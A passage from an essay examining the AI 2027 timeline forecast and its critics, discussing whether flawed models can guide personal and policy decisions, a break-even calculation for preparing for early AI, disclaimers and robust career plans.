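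The same critic also mentioned *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 paper that linked high public debt to low economic growth. Politicians used the paper to justify spending cuts in Europe. A spreadsheet error had left five of 20 countries out of an average, and outsiders found the error in 2013, after the authors shared the spreadsheet. This example supports publishing more of a model, because readers with only the finished result could not have found the error.

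### Whether a flawed model can guide action

A writer who works on AI governance answered the physicist in an essay about the practical value of flawed models. The writer accepted most of the technical criticism and had already set the chance of accelerating growth to nearly zero when experimenting with the code. But the writer objected that the physicist worried about the few people overreacting to AI when almost everyone else was doing nothing. People who stay in their jobs are also relying on a model of the future, usually one that nobody has written down.

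The writer looked for life decisions influenced by *AI 2027* and found people who were saving less or postponing children. The writer thought these were fair precautions that would do no irreversible damage if AI arrived late, and that even a computer science student who dropped out to work on AI safety would be fine. This view is too relaxed, at least about children, because some people who postpone having them will no longer be able to.

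Publishing a weak model can also harm the public. Another commenter feared that forecasts of imminent AGI would be used to justify a more hostile American policy towards China, and considered a war between great powers more likely in the next decade than an AI takeover. The writer conceded that in governance a false alarm might do more harm than a missed warning, but thought this was far from obvious.

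A simple calculation shows when the quality of the forecast matters. Suppose that preparing for early AI wastes a certain amount if AI comes late, and gains a certain amount if it comes early. Preparing is worthwhile if

probability of early AI > waste ÷ (waste + gain)

Lifland's updated models gave a roughly 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. If the gain is nine times the waste, the threshold for preparing is 10%, so anyone who accepted that range would prepare, and corrections that kept the estimate within it would not change the decision. If the gain is only twice the waste, the threshold is 33%, and the decision depends on which version of the model is right. If the waste is three times the gain, the threshold is 75%, and nobody who accepts the range should prepare.

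The essay's argument works best for cheap precautions, which are justified even if the probability of early AI is modest. But anyone who believes an early date can't be ruled out can justify those precautions without a simulation. For expensive or irreversible decisions, the exact probability matters more, and that is what a weak model is least able to estimate. A flawed model is most useful for decisions between these extremes, where it can show that the choice depends on one particular guess that deserves more investigation.

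### Specialists and people who see only the chart

Publishing a weak model mainly benefits people who can examine how it works. With the AI 2027 model, they could run the speed-up equation backwards, compare the simulation with the published chart and argue with Lifland about the growth curve. They could not have done any of this if the team had published only the year 2027.

A technically trained reader who only skims the write-up of a serious forecast may be misled as easily as anyone else. In Eriksson's experiment, a nonsense equation did not impress readers with technical training, but it was plainly irrelevant to the abstracts. The equations in a serious forecast are relevant and mostly make sense. The faults in the AI 2027 model were in its choice of curve, its ranges and a line of code, and finding them took many hours.

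A model can't clarify a forecast's assumptions for people who see only a headline or a chart. At most they learn that somebody did a calculation, which is a poor guide to whether the conclusion is right. They may still benefit if specialists find an error and journalists report it, as long as the correction gets about as much attention as the original claim.

### Disclaimers, several forecasts and robust plans

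As a remedy, a commenter suggested a prominent disclaimer labelling the graphs in *AI 2027* "for illustrative purposes only". Lifland thought this label was too strong for graphs that came from a model he took seriously, but he accepted it for the chart he had apologized for. He feared that even a milder notice about the role of judgement might lead people to dismiss the forecast.

Results from van der Bles and colleagues suggest that this fear is exaggerated. Their verbal warning cut trust in a number by about one point on a seven-point scale, and trust in its source by much less. If readers had overestimated how much of a forecast came from data, that drop might be an improvement. The results also suggest that a weak disclaimer may do nothing, since the word "estimated" had no effect. The footnote in *AI 2027* about its authors' medians was probably too mild and too easy to miss.

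A better disclaimer could name the two or three guesses that matter most and give the date that results from changing each. People who will never read a sensitivity audit would then learn its main finding. For the original time horizon model, the disclaimer might have included a note that the median date moves by years if AI does not speed up research before it can do all the coding.

Another remedy is to show several forecasters' results side by side, as the AI 2027 supplement did. This is good practice, but all three sets of estimates went through models that the same team had designed, and comparing results from forecasters who share a model can't reveal an error in its structure. One of the physicist's defenders proposed a wider collection, including models in which progress slows or stops, with very little weight on the AI 2027 model. Someone would still have to choose the weights, and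 the experiments with wider and narrower ranges suggest that many readers would not notice how far apart the results were.

The physicist preferred to change plans rather than the forecast, and advised people to look for plans that would work despite extreme uncertainty about AI and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face". A commenter who had defended the forecast largely agreed, saying that people should mostly avoid actions that would be disastrous if AI arrived late. For example, people can decide to learn a skill that is useful whether AI arrives early or late without predicting the date.

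The governance writer doubted that such plans always exist. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration right away, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. Doing half of each could be a poor choice on either timeline. A movement can split its members between the two approaches, but one person choosing a career often can't do both. That person still needs a rough probability for each date, and the physicist's critics complained that the critique never gave one for AGI by 2030.
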